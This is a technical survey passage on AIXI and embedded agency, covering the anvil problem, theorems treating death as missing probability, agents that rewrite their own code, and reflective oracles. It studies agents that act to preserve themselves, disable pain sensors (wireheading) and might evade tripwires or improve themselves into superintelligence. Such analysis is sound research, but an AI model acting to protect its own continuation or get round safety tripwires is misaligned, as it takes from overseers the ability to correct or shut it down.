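AIXI would avoid an anvil if it expected less reward afterwards, even if it had no concept of death. One commenter imagined AIXI running on several machines that are in different places and pool their data. Each time a machine broke, the agent would lose the ability to see and act in that place, so it could infer what losing all of them would mean. Another commenter objected that a camera feed from New York going black would not by itself give the agent a reason to care. The agent would also have to notice that its goals were easier to reach in cities where the machine still worked. AIXI can notice this because reward is part of every percept, but only if the losses lower its reward.

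Learning from what happens to others is harder. A third commenter proposed putting several AIXItls in a room where they could watch each other and read each other's observations and rewards. When an anvil hit one of them, the rest would see its data turn to garbage and might conclude that anvils were bad for machines like themselves. A sceptic had already objected to a simpler version of this idea, saying that one machine's destruction does not end another's percepts and is just one more observation to the survivor.

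Bensinger makes a related objection about an agent that finds a computer whose outputs always match its own. AIXI could learn how the computer works, and even how to improve it, but would treat it as a tool like a shovel and would not expect any change to it to end AIXI's own percepts. The commenter who had proposed the example thought AIXI would still protect the computer, because losing it would mean losing the ability to affect its rewards. This seems right unless AIXI expects to gain another way of affecting them, which Bensinger thinks it might. For example, an agent that has always moved objects through a clumsy body could expect to lift heavier ones by telepathy once the body is gone.

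Paul Christiano's *AIXI and Existential Despair* argues that even a correct hypothesis might not help. If the agent is unsure whether the physics-only model or the spliced one is correct, only the spliced model affects its choices. Under that model the agent has no reason to protect the computer, so it is as self-destructive as if it had never considered the correct hypothesis.

So an approximation of AIXI might drop the anvil. But an anonymous AIXI specialist replied to Bensinger that any learner, including a person, may fail to learn that an act is fatal before doing it, whether or not it knows its own algorithm. One commenter remarked that their own children would have maimed or killed themselves long ago if their parents hadn't taken precautions. Bensinger answered that a newborn makes mistakes because it lacks data, and that it will stop making them as it grows up and gets more. AIXI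 also makes mistakes because its prior is biased. Bensinger conceded that the criticism would be badly wrong if AIXI did eventually form a concept of death.

### Training at the edge of a cliff

Xia proposes raising AIXI like a child. A person watches the robot and controls its reward, lowering it slightly when the robot starts to lift an anvil and raising it when the robot backs away from a volcano. Near a cliff, the punishments grow with every step towards the edge. AIXI is very good at extending patterns, so it should predict something terrible at the edge without having to go over.

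Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn only what its trainers consider deadly, which leaves it unprepared for dangers they overlook. A blanket fear of cliffs would also make a robot useless for rescuing mountain climbers. And small punishments may not be enough, because AIXI might suspect that there was a large reward at the bottom of a cliff and jump to find out. When Xia suggests larger punishments, Bensinger answers that the expected punishment might have to match all the reward the agent could still receive before its horizon. Fear of that punishment might then dominate everything the agent did.

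The most serious difficulty arises when the trainer leaves. Suppose the robot loses 1 point at three metres from the edge, 2 points at two metres and 4 points at one metre. These data fit a program in which the punishment depends only on distance, and also one in which it requires a hand near the button as well. The distance-only program is shorter, so AIXI may favour it at first. But AIXI has seen the hand move before each punishment, and it can test the alternative by walking to within three metres of the edge while the trainer is away. If it loses no points, that rules out the distance-only program, along with its prediction of a terrible punishment at the edge.

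This undoes the training, but the robot won't necessarily jump. AIXI would still need to expect more reward from jumping than from staying. It also keeps anything it has learned about falls in other ways, such as by seeing dropped equipment break or losing the use of a wheel after a hard bump, because its explanations of those events don't involve the button.

A pain sensor that lowers the reward as the robot's surface heats up works whether or not a trainer is watching, and the engineers do not have to explain to the agent what its body is. One defender of AIXI argued that such signals would generalise, because a program with the rule that bodily damage lowers reward is shorter than one that lists fire, lava, acid and sharks as harmful but leaves out anvils. People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly, which weakens one of Bensinger's arguments, that humans avoid dropping anvils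 on their heads because they understand themselves as part of nature. Pain may explain much of this caution. But a pain signal has to arrive before the damage is fatal, and a capable agent might disable the sensor, which would be a form of wireheading.

Xia also suggests two ways to build a fear of death into AIXI directly. The first is to start it in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body breaks. Bensinger replies that the fear will disappear if the agent tests this belief, and that if it is too frightened to test it, the falsehood may distort its other predictions. The second is to delete every hypothesis in which good rewards follow the signs of imminent death, but nobody can list in advance every pattern of pixels that a camera might record just before the agent is destroyed.

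### Missing probability as the chance of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, put the subject on a formal footing. They interpret the probability that a semimeasure loses at each step as the probability that the agent dies. For an environment $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, it is

$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha),$$

where $e$ runs over the possible next percepts. If no percept arrives, the agent cannot act again, because its policy gives an action only for histories that end in a percept. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and a reward of 0 with probability 1/4. The missing quarter is the chance that the action kills the agent.

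Death can also be described as a state that the agent never leaves and in which it receives the same percept forever. Martin and colleagues proved that the two descriptions give every policy the same value if the reward in the death state is 0. The second description assigns the missing probability to a death percept, so the probabilities add up to one. Because this percept has a reward of 0, it doesn't change any expected reward. In the example, the action's immediate expected reward is 1/2 under either description. An agent that rescaled the two listed probabilities to add up to one would calculate 2/3 and ignore the risk of death.

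The anonymous specialist had similarly told Bensinger that AIXI need not distinguish between an end to its observations and an endless black picture with a fixed reward. In the theorem, that reward is 0. The theorem also weakens the anvil argument's second premise, because an agent can take death into account without explicitly representing it.

The theorem uses the recursive definition of value. In Hutter's one-line formula, by contrast, a program that stops before the horizon contributes nothing, so death also cancels the rewards the agent would have collected before dying.

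### How the sign of the rewards changes the choice

Death has a value of 0, so whether it is attractive depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that already knows its environment and has at least one action whose value is not zero. If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

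For example, suppose an agent has ten steps left and would receive a reward of 0.5 at each. Someone then lowers every reward by 1.

| Rewards | Stay alive for ten steps | Die now |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 0 |
| Lowered by 1, death as missing probability | 10 × (−0.5) = −5 | 0 |
| Lowered by 1, death as an explicit state | 10 × (−0.5) = −5 | 10 × (−1) = −10 |

The agent stays alive with the original rewards but chooses to die after the shift. Normally, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change an agent's choices, because every option loses equally. But missing probability has no reward to subtract from, so the shift only makes staying alive worse. If the designer models death as an explicit state and subtracts the same amount from its reward, the agent chooses to stay alive again.

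Death is the worst possible outcome for the agent when rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they usually do, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. For the chess-playing agent, which can get either +1 or −1, death falls in between, so if it is certain to lose its last game, it does better to die before losing.

These theorems concern certain death, but an agent with positive rewards may still accept a risk of death. Suppose the agent in the example can take an action that kills it at once with probability 0.4 and otherwise gives a reward of 1 at each of the ten steps. The action's expected total reward is 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is more than 5, so the agent takes it.

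Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. Negative rewards would make an agent seek death, so it would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence. Unlike other proposed tripwires, this one needs no explicit condition that a clever agent could learn to evade. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous and that it would be hard to design a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself.

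### Why surviving makes AIXI more confident

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it can learn only while it is alive. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, in which some actions carry a risk of death. Let $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ be the safe version of the same environment, which rescales the probabilities of the next percept so that they add up to one. At every step the agent survives, the ratio of AIXI's weights on the two changes as follows:

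$$\frac{w_\mu}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{w_\mu}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}}\times\bigl(1-L_\mu\bigr).$$

The last factor is never more than 1, so the true environment can never gain weight relative to the other version. If each step carries a 10 percent risk of death and AIXI starts with equal weight on the two versions, it estimates its risk at 5 percent. After surviving ten steps it puts the risk at about 2.6 percent, and after fifty at about 0.05 percent, although the real risk is still 10 percent.

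Martin and colleagues also proved that, in a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the history it actually experiences, whatever the true risk. In the proof, the expected squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe version of the environment add up to at most $\ln 2$ times the length of the shortest program for the safe version. This bound is finite, so the differences must tend to zero. They attribute the result to an observation selection effect, in which only the agent's death could be evidence for the dangerous environment, and the agent cannot learn from its own death.

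Nothing AIXI sees can correct this, because both versions predict the same percepts for an agent that survives. Even seeing anvils destroy a hundred other robots would not change the ratio between the two versions. A simplicity prior gives only limited protection. It favours the dangerous version because the safe version is the same program plus an instruction to rescale. If that instruction adds 20 bits, the initial odds favour the dangerous version by about a million to one. At a 10 percent risk per step, the odds become even after AIXI survives about 132 steps.

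This is less irrational than it sounds. In the dangerous world, an agent has only about one chance in a million of surviving 132 steps, so one that does survive has good reason to suspect that it was never in danger. The problem arises only in worlds where the agent has survived by luck, because it then keeps taking the same risk with growing confidence until it is destroyed.

An agent that avoids danger does not become confident in this way. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with one safe action and another that is like jumping off a cliff. If AIXI never jumps, the version of the environment where jumping is safe and the version where it is deadly make identical predictions about everything AIXI does, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. AIXI becomes sure that it will go on living, but it can still believe that a jump would kill it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions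 of Optimality* makes the broader point that AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. Whether AIXI expects the jump to kill it therefore depends on its prior and on what it has learned elsewhere.

### When the world overrides the agent's actions

Hutter does not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. According to Wyeth's summary of Hutter's view in a comment under *The Problem with AIXI*, an agent with a camera will see itself act, much as a person writing sees their hand and pen, and will use this to build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could also discover that its choices have physical causes. They eventually found that they had been using different definitions of what AIXI does after a history containing actions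 it would not have chosen.

AIXI's definition leaves this case open, since an AIXI that always follows its own policy never encounters such a history. But an electrode in its hardware could produce one. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0, and AIXI's formula selects Left but the electrode changes the output to Right. The simplest extension of AIXI treats the record of actions as accurate. According to that record, AIXI pulled Right and got 0, which is what the right lever normally gives, so AIXI learns nothing about the electrode. Wyeth compares this agent to someone who takes over the controller after watching a clumsy friend play a video game, since the friend's bad moves carry no information about the rules of the game.

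Wyeth's alternative ignores the record of actions and works out from the percepts alone what AIXI would have done at each step:

$$a^*_t=\pi^{\text{AIXI}}\bigl(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}\bigr).$$

Here $\pi^{\text{AIXI}}$ is AIXI's policy with a fixed rule for breaking ties. This agent finds that it chose Left, saw its arm pull the right lever and got 0. Programs in which the electrode swaps the levers gain weight, which gives AIXI a reason to avoid electrodes. The recalculation at step $t$ takes roughly $t$ times as long to converge, but an ε-optimal version is still limit computable.

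The agent treats damage to its choices as interference between the choice and the world. The anonymous specialist had similarly suggested to Bensinger that an environment where one action starts to have the effect of another after step 718 is just a different computable environment.

Wyeth proved a theorem that makes the idea precise. Let $f$ be a rule that changes the agent's chosen actions, possibly at random, and let $\mu_f$ be the environment $\mu$ with this interference built in. An AIXI whose actions are changed by $f$ in $\mu$ receives every sequence of percepts with the same probability as an unmodified AIXI in $\mu_f$, so its expected reward is also the same. If $f$ and $\mu$ are computable, $\mu_f$ belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class, so AIXI can learn about the interference as it learns about anything else. A second version of the theorem covers agents whose percepts include their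 actual movements, as if seen in a mirror.

Wyeth relies on training to extend the argument from electrodes to anvils. Before giving the agent powerful actuators, engineers would show it data about the outside world and tamper with its hardware in ways that do no lasting harm. The agent would learn that physical changes to a particular machine corrupt its actions. Given the physics it already knows, the simplest rule that explains this should also predict that dropping an anvil on the machine would corrupt its actions permanently, possibly with a reward of 0 from then on. This training avoids the selection effect that Martin and colleagues describe, because the agent survives the tampering and can learn from it.

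The account also partly answers Christiano. When nobody is tampering with the hardware, the agent's actions are very difficult to predict from physics, while the recalculation gives them with certainty. Wyeth therefore expects that hypotheses in which the agent's choices control its movements will predict better under normal conditions and worse only when something interferes.

The argument that surviving some tampering would teach the agent to avoid a fatal anvil is still informal. The theorem shows that the modified agent is on a par with an ordinary AIXI in $\mu_f$, but an ordinary AIXI can still do something fatal before it has learned better. Nobody has proved how much tampering the agent would need to experience, or that it would generalise to the anvil rather than learn some other rule that fits the same data. Wyeth's argument also assumes a very good approximation of AIXI, because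 a weaker one would recalculate its past actions imperfectly. As a weaker approximation gained computing power, it might see its own earlier mistakes as interference and conclude that more computing power reduces interference. That would give it a reason to improve itself, which AIXI otherwise lacks. Wyeth has not been able to prove that this would happen, because the approximations may not converge stably.

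## When the world can read or change the agent's code

Anvils and electrodes affect what an agent perceives or does, but a world can also respond to the program that produces the actions. Two robots that make the same moves may get different rewards because someone has read their memory or measured how hot they are running. AIXI cannot represent this because each of its hypotheses takes only the actions as input, so under any one of them, two agents that act alike have the same expected rewards.

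### Copying a program's output

A simple example comes from Botworld, a toy universe in which robots move around a grid and can inspect the registers that hold each other's programs. Two robots stand in neighbouring cells. The left robot runs AIXI, and its reward is the value of whatever is in the left cell at the end. The right robot holds a valuable item. Once the left robot has spent two turns in its cell, the right robot reads the left robot's code. If that code is exactly the smallest Turing machine that never acts, the right robot moves left with the item. Otherwise it stays put.

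The best plan is for the robot to move right and then replace its own program with the do-nothing machine. Suppose the AIXI robot searches through programs, finds one that does this, and copies its output. The robot moves right and then does nothing, but the program rewrote itself only in simulation. The robot's registers still hold the search code, so the other robot finds the wrong program and keeps the item.

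One commenter objected that AIXI uses programs to predict its environment and does not look for a program to imitate. The objection is correct, and the example fits AIXItl better because AIXItl carries out the output of its best candidate. Another commenter pointed out that AIXI would learn from the failure, because any hypothesis that predicted a reward for doing nothing would lose all its weight. That would stop AIXI from repeating the mistake, but it would not let AIXI win, because none of its output signals reprograms the robot.

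### The Precommitment game

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the idea into a game that AIXItl can play many times and learn from. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with an item worth $1, and a robot called Omega starts in the right cell with one worth $100. After five steps, Rob's reward is the value of the items in the left cell, provided that Rob is there too. Omega will trade its item for Rob's, but only if Rob has visibly committed itself to the trade. To win, Rob has to do the following:

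| Step | Rob's part |
|---|---|
| 1 | Move right, into Omega's cell |
| 2 | Hold the required code in its first eight registers while Omega inspects them |
| 3 | Drop the $1 item while Omega drops the $100 item |
| 4 | Pick up the $100 item |
| 5 | Move left |

Omega can't simulate Rob, whose program might be an enormous AIXItl, so it reads only the eight registers. They must contain the command to drop the item, a short program that issues this command at the next step, and loops that make Rob wait before and after. Rob's other registers may hold anything, and Rob may run any code after the last loop ends. Omega will reject some robots that would have dropped the item, but every robot it accepts will drop it.

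Now suppose that Rob runs AIXItl, with Rob's input and output registers as AIXItl's two channels. The game repeats and Rob's memory carries over, so AIXItl can gather plenty of data. Soares argues that it will still never get the $100, however large it is and however long it trains:

1. AIXItl finds a candidate program that outputs the five correct commands.
2. It copies the first command, and Rob moves right.
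3. Omega inspects the registers and finds AIXItl's search code instead of the commitment.
4. Omega keeps its item. If AIXItl copies the "drop" command anyway, Rob has given up its dollar for nothing.

AIXItl controls only the output register, and the machine runs the same search code at the next step whatever AIXItl writes there. By contrast, a tiny program written for this game wins every time.

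AIXItl can lose even when its predictions are correct. After enough rounds, it could correctly predict that none of its action sequences will earn the $100, and stay at home with its dollar. That is its best available option, because the winning move is not available to it. The game is therefore a counterexample to Hutter's claim that AIXItl outperforms every other agent under the same limits. That claim can hold only if the world responds solely to the agent's outputs.

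### Letting AIXItl write to its own registers

An obvious repair is to connect AIXItl's output to Rob's program registers. Soares objects that the machine would then be AIXItl only for the first step. After that, it would run whatever AIXItl had written, and the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply. The new program might not even model its environment. One commenter expected such an agent to do badly because it would start with no knowledge of self-modification and would almost certainly overwrite itself with something useless.

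Another commenter proposed a safer arrangement. AIXItl's action would be a complete program for the robot. Before running it, the machine would store a backup of AIXItl that the new program could not alter. The program would have to be in a language that guarantees it will finish, and its last instruction would be to reload the backup. AIXItl would output a rather long action and later receive a percept, as usual. The commenter concluded that a machine running AIXItl can rewrite its code after all.

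With some adjustment for the waiting loops, this approach should win the Precommitment game, because Omega ignores the registers that would hold the backup. It would not win the first Botworld example, where the other robot demands the do-nothing machine and nothing else, because a backup anywhere in memory would violate that demand. As long as AIXItl survives somewhere in the machine, someone can design a game that depends on the part of memory that holds it.

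### Computation that heats the machine

An agent's program can also matter when nobody reads it. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the Heating Up game, in which an agent faces a box containing ten prizes. It can take one prize, or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking the box requires reversing a hash, which takes a great deal of computing. The box contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys itself and all the prizes.

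AIXItl runs its enormous search before every action, even when the choice is easy. If the search sets off the thermometer, AIXItl gets no reward whichever action it selects, while a one-line program that always takes a single prize gets a reward of 1.

In an earlier version, Rob and Omega each receive 2 if both cooperate. If Rob exploits a cooperating Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0, but working out how to do this takes heavy computation. If Omega defects, each gets 1. A cautious Omega defects whenever Rob heats up, so AIXItl gets 1 even if it was going to cooperate. One commenter suggested that Rob could run heavy computations in every round and still cooperate in most of them. Omega would then learn nothing from Rob's temperature and might do better by cooperating. This wouldn't help against an Omega that has committed to defecting against any hot robot.

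Another commenter asked whether a temperature sensor would solve the problem, since the agent would then observe the heat. Soares replied that AIXItl would almost certainly still fail because it cannot consider computing less for a few steps. With a sensor, it might learn to switch on a fan, but not to skip its search, because skipping the search is not one of its actions.

Soares uses the game to criticise the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, which Shane Legg and Hutter published in 2007. It scores an agent by its total reward in every computable environment, with more weight on simpler ones:

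$$LH(A)=\sum_{M}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,R_M(A).$$

Here $M$ is an environment, $\langle M\rangle$ is its length in bits, and $R_M(A)$ is the total reward that agent $A$ collects in it, which must lie between 0 and 1. $A$ is a function from observations to actions. Suppose one program takes one prize immediately, and another spends an hour trying to reverse the hash before choosing the same action. They are the same function, so they have the same score, but only the first gets the prize.

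Soares concludes that no combination of $M$ and $A$ can represent this game, and that the measure is ill-defined wherever the world does not divide cleanly into agent and environment. A better measure would have to locate the agent within its universe and specify which actions it could have taken. Nobody knew how to do either in general. Even in this game, whether an agent could crack the box without overheating depends on its hardware. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had proposed a measure for agents whose environment computes them and can modify them, but Soares notes that someone must first supply a probability distribution over environments.

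### Agents that choose their next program

In these games, Rob needs to change its program to satisfy someone else. An agent might also want to change its program to think better or faster. AIXI's formula doesn't cover such improvements, because it already assumes the best possible action at every future step. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests that an agent's model of its environment should include its own physical implementation, so that it can predict the results of upgrading its sensors or computing power.

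Self-modification can also be part of the action itself. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) defines an action as a pair

$$a_t=(\check a_t,\,\pi_{t+1}),$$

where $\check a_t$ is an ordinary action, such as moving left, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that will choose the next action. The agent can no longer evaluate a plan by assuming the best action at each later step. It has to work out what the policies it selects would do. The paper also assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility, and the true behaviour of the world, do not depend on the modifications themselves. This rules out the Precommitment game, since Omega pays for the contents of Rob's registers.

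*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) studies agents modelled on AIXI that can rewrite their own code and whose environment can read that code. It compares four kinds of agent, which respectively seek reward, a fixed goal, accurate predictions and knowledge. The test is a dilemma called the Simpleton Gambit, in which a famous scientist whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy forever, but also as intelligent as a stone.

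LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that an agent that maximises utility should accept the offer if it is genuine, because nothing else would give it as much. Suppose an agent expects 0.6 reward per step for the next 100 steps, a total of 60. A genuine operation would give it 1 per step, a total of 100, while a fake one would leave it with 0 and without the intelligence it needs to recover. The agent should accept if it thinks the offer is more than 60 percent likely to be genuine. Intelligence matters in this calculation only for the reward it can bring.

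An agent that can cripple itself is in a sense mortal, even if its body stays intact. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) credits Orseau and Ring, among others, with showing that an agent can avoid harming itself if it modifies itself directly and can predict the results. Such an agent could still accept the gambit, because "harm" here means a loss of utility. The paper adds that researchers had mostly neglected a harder case, in which ordinary actions change the agent's program and the agent does not know the consequences beforehand.

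### When the world can write the code

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, let the environment change the agent's code as well as read it. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program that will actually run. The value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\Bigl[w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t\bigl(h',\,c(h')\bigr)\Bigr].$$

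The observation $o$ has two parts: ordinary information $o''$ and the agent's new code $c$. The function $\rho$ gives the probability of each observation, $h'$ is the history extended by the latest action and observation, $u$ is its utility, and $w$ is the weight on that time step. The important term is $c(h')$, the action the new code would choose, where AIXI's formula would have the best available action. This agent, unlike AIXI, can therefore foresee that damage to its code will lead to bad decisions.

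The model still leaves out the time and heat that computation involves, because an infinitely fast machine outside the environment runs the code. The agent could represent Omega's inspection of its registers, but not the Heating Up game.

Ring and Orseau also define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They argue that this agent will stop exploring in some environments. Suppose it suspects that action 0 will delete its code for one step and that action 1 is harmless. Once this suspicion is strong enough, the agent will never take action 0 again, even if the danger has passed.

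The reward-seeking agent can behave like the survival agent. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that knows its environment, can set its own reward to the maximum, and risks having its code replaced by a program that always does the same useless thing. It receives a reward of 1 as long as its code survives and 0 if it loses its code, so its best policy is exactly the survival agent's. The argument covers only this case, although Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

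An agent that wants to improve itself also needs a way to judge its successor. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that approve a change to their code only if they can prove it is safe. Such an agent rejects obviously good changes if its logic for reasoning about successors is too weak, but a logic that is too strong becomes inconsistent, and the agent may then approve obviously bad changes.

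### Whether AIXI could learn that its code matters

Several commenters on the Precommitment game thought critics underestimated AIXI's learning rule. One pointed to the hypotheses in which another part of the world takes control of the robot after a certain step, and argued that AIXI could influence this "successor" before the handover. The commenter saw no reason in principle why an agent like AIXI could not reason about self-modification, given enough protection from fatal mistakes during its training.

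Others raised two difficulties. The successor in such a hypothesis must be computable, so it cannot be AIXI itself. More seriously, the hypothesis must gain enough weight before the first modification, when AIXI has not yet seen what a modification does. Watching other robots modify themselves might provide some evidence, but AIXI would still have to connect those robots with its own hardware.

Soares was concerned about the prior and about what the agent can do, and did not claim that the learning rule could not discover such facts. Soares thought that AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory matched its calculations, but would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting them. Wyeth's modified AIXI, which recalculates its past choices, might well pay, but this change does not help with the Precommitment game. AIXI could learn the rule perfectly by watching Omega trade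 with a hundred committed robots, and still have no action that puts the right code in its own registers. Something else in the world, such as another robot, would have to rewrite them.

### Wyeth's defence

Wyeth's first reply to Soares is that AIXI has no code to expose, because no program computes it. Soares mostly avoids this problem by discussing AIXItl, but Wyeth warns that the outcome may depend on how someone approximates AIXI. The reply corrects the objection's wording more than its substance, because any physical approximation has some code, and Omega rejects every machine whose first eight registers do not hold the commitment.

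Wyeth also thinks that such situations almost never occur, and calls even the heat example far-fetched. This is convincing for a stranger who demands particular contents in eight registers, but less so for heat. A robot on a low battery has the same difficulty as one facing the prize box, even though no adversary is involved.

Wyeth suggests giving the agent a mental workspace. An inner program that approximates AIXI would act on the world, and would also choose which calculations an outer program runs and observe the results. Wyeth compares this to a patient whose doctor will provide a cure only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern. People cannot control individual neurons, but they can direct their attention and choose roughly what to think about. The workspace would give an agent similar control, and Wyeth thinks this would bring it to about human level in such games.

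The workspace would work if Omega inspected only the outer program, but the agent would fail just as AIXItl does if Omega inspected the inner one. In the Heating Up game, the agent could suspend its outer calculations, but the inner program would keep computing, so the result would depend on how much heat that program gave off. Wyeth admits that stopping at one level is a little inelegant, but doubts that further levels of thinking about thinking would be much use. Soares thinks an ideal agent should win these games and does not accept human performance as the standard.

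Finally, Wyeth argues that if someone uses an agent's code without running it, the problem is one of engineering that no general theory of decisions will solve, because the best design depends on who is looking and what they want to see. Wyeth considers security and cryptography the appropriate tools. This may be good practical advice, but Wyeth thereby concedes much of what Soares set out to show, because if the best program depends on such details, AIXI's formula cannot define the best embodied agent. Wyeth accepts that the original AIXI does not model self-improving AI, but wants to delay such systems and would welcome a proof that direct approximations of AIXI cannot improve themselves.

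### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the limiting case, in which the other party cares only about what the agent will choose, not which program makes the choice. A reliable predictor offers a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and the agent may take both or only the closed one. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under causal decision theory, which judges actions by what they cause, the agent should take both, since its choice cannot change what is already in the box. Wyeth replies, with some hesitation, that the predictor would usually have to simulate the agent, so an agent that does not know whether it is the simulation should take only the closed box. If the chance of being the simulation is one half, that choice gains an expected $500,000 and gives up an expected $500. The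 reply depends on the predictor running a copy and on the copy wanting the original to get the money, so it fails if the predictor relies instead on a proof or on statistics about similar agents. It also fits AIXI poorly, because AIXI maximises its own future rewards, and a simulated AIXI that is switched off after choosing would gain nothing from the million. If the game repeats, AIXI may not need the reply, because its hypothesis class includes a simple environment that pays $1 million for taking only the closed box and $1,000 for taking both. AIXI could learn this rule if it tried both choices, without any theory of how the predictor works.

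## Letting the hypotheses contain the agent: reflective oracles

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and no program computes AIXI's policy, so none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI. Enlarging the hypothesis class usually doesn't help, because reasoning about the larger class takes a more powerful agent, which is again outside the class. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute showed how to stop this regress with an imaginary device, the reflective oracle. An agent with access to one can have hypotheses that contain its own policy or other agents as powerful as itself.

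### Programs that predict each other

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of matching pennies to introduce the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's source code. If the first player is going to choose heads, the second can work this out and choose tails. But the first can work that out too, and will choose tails instead. Every other combination leads to a similar contradiction. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes, because each simulation contains another simulation.

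A halting oracle, which reports whether any ordinary program stops, would let a player predict every ordinary program. It wouldn't let the player predict the opponent, who also has the oracle, because the oracle doesn't cover programs that use it. A stronger oracle would cover those programs, but not the ones that use the stronger oracle.

Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI, has the same problem. It must always produce a prediction, even though some of its programs run forever. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers an oracle that reports a program's output if there is one and otherwise gives an arbitrary answer. This oracle also fails, because a program can query it for the program's own output and then return the opposite.

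Game theory avoids the contradiction in matching pennies by letting the players randomise. If each chooses heads with probability one half, neither can gain by changing strategy, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. However, game theory has to list the players separately from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that could treat other agents as ordinary parts of their environment, like rocks or clouds, so they put the randomness into the oracle.

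### The exact definition

A query to a reflective oracle consists of a probabilistic Turing machine $T$ (one that can flip coins), an input $x$, and a rational number $p$ between 0 and 1. The question is whether $T$, given $x$, outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$, and the oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. The machine $T$ may query the same oracle. The oracle can answer at random, with a fresh coin flip for each call.

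Let $\lambda^O_T(1\mid x)$ be the probability that $T$ outputs 1 when it runs with oracle $O$, and let $O(T,x,p)$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, define $O$ as reflective if every query satisfies two conditions:

$$\lambda^O_T(1\mid x)>p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1,$$

$$\lambda^O_T(0\mid x)>1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0.$$

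If neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer or randomise.

Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A standard result in computability theory lets the machine refer to its own source code in this way. If the oracle answers yes with probability $a$, the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-a$.

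- If $a$ is below one half, the machine outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle has to answer yes every time and $a$ must be 1.
- If $a$ is above one half, the machine outputs 0 more than half the time, so the oracle has to answer no every time and $a$ must be 0.

Both cases are contradictory, so $a = 1/2$. The machine then outputs 1 exactly half the time, neither condition applies, and the oracle may randomise. If the machine instead queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.7, the only consistent oracle answers yes with probability 0.3, and the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.7.

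The oracle must also handle machines that might run forever. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for every $p$ below 0.5 and no for every $p$ above 0.7. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly stricter definition, in which the answers switch from yes to no at a single point between these limits. A program can narrow down this point by asking about 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on.

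If the switch comes at 0.6, the program treats the machine as one that outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The oracle has divided the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. It completes every machine's semimeasure into an ordinary probability measure this way, but Leike and colleagues proved that no machine can use reflective oracles to solve the halting problem.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

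The definition is circular, because the machines' behaviour depends on the oracle's answers and the answers have to match the machines' behaviour. The proof that a consistent solution exists uses a fixed-point theorem.

The contrary machine is a small example. For each possible value of $a$, the two conditions determine which replies the oracle may give. The reply must be 1 if $a$ is below one half and 0 if $a$ is above it, but any reply from 0 to 1 is permitted if $a$ is exactly one half. A graph of the permitted replies against $a$ therefore has a high horizontal line, a vertical line at one half and a low horizontal line. A consistent oracle corresponds to a point where the reply equals $a$, and the vertical line contains one. If the oracle had to give a definite answer, the graph would have only the two horizontal lines, and neither contains such a point.

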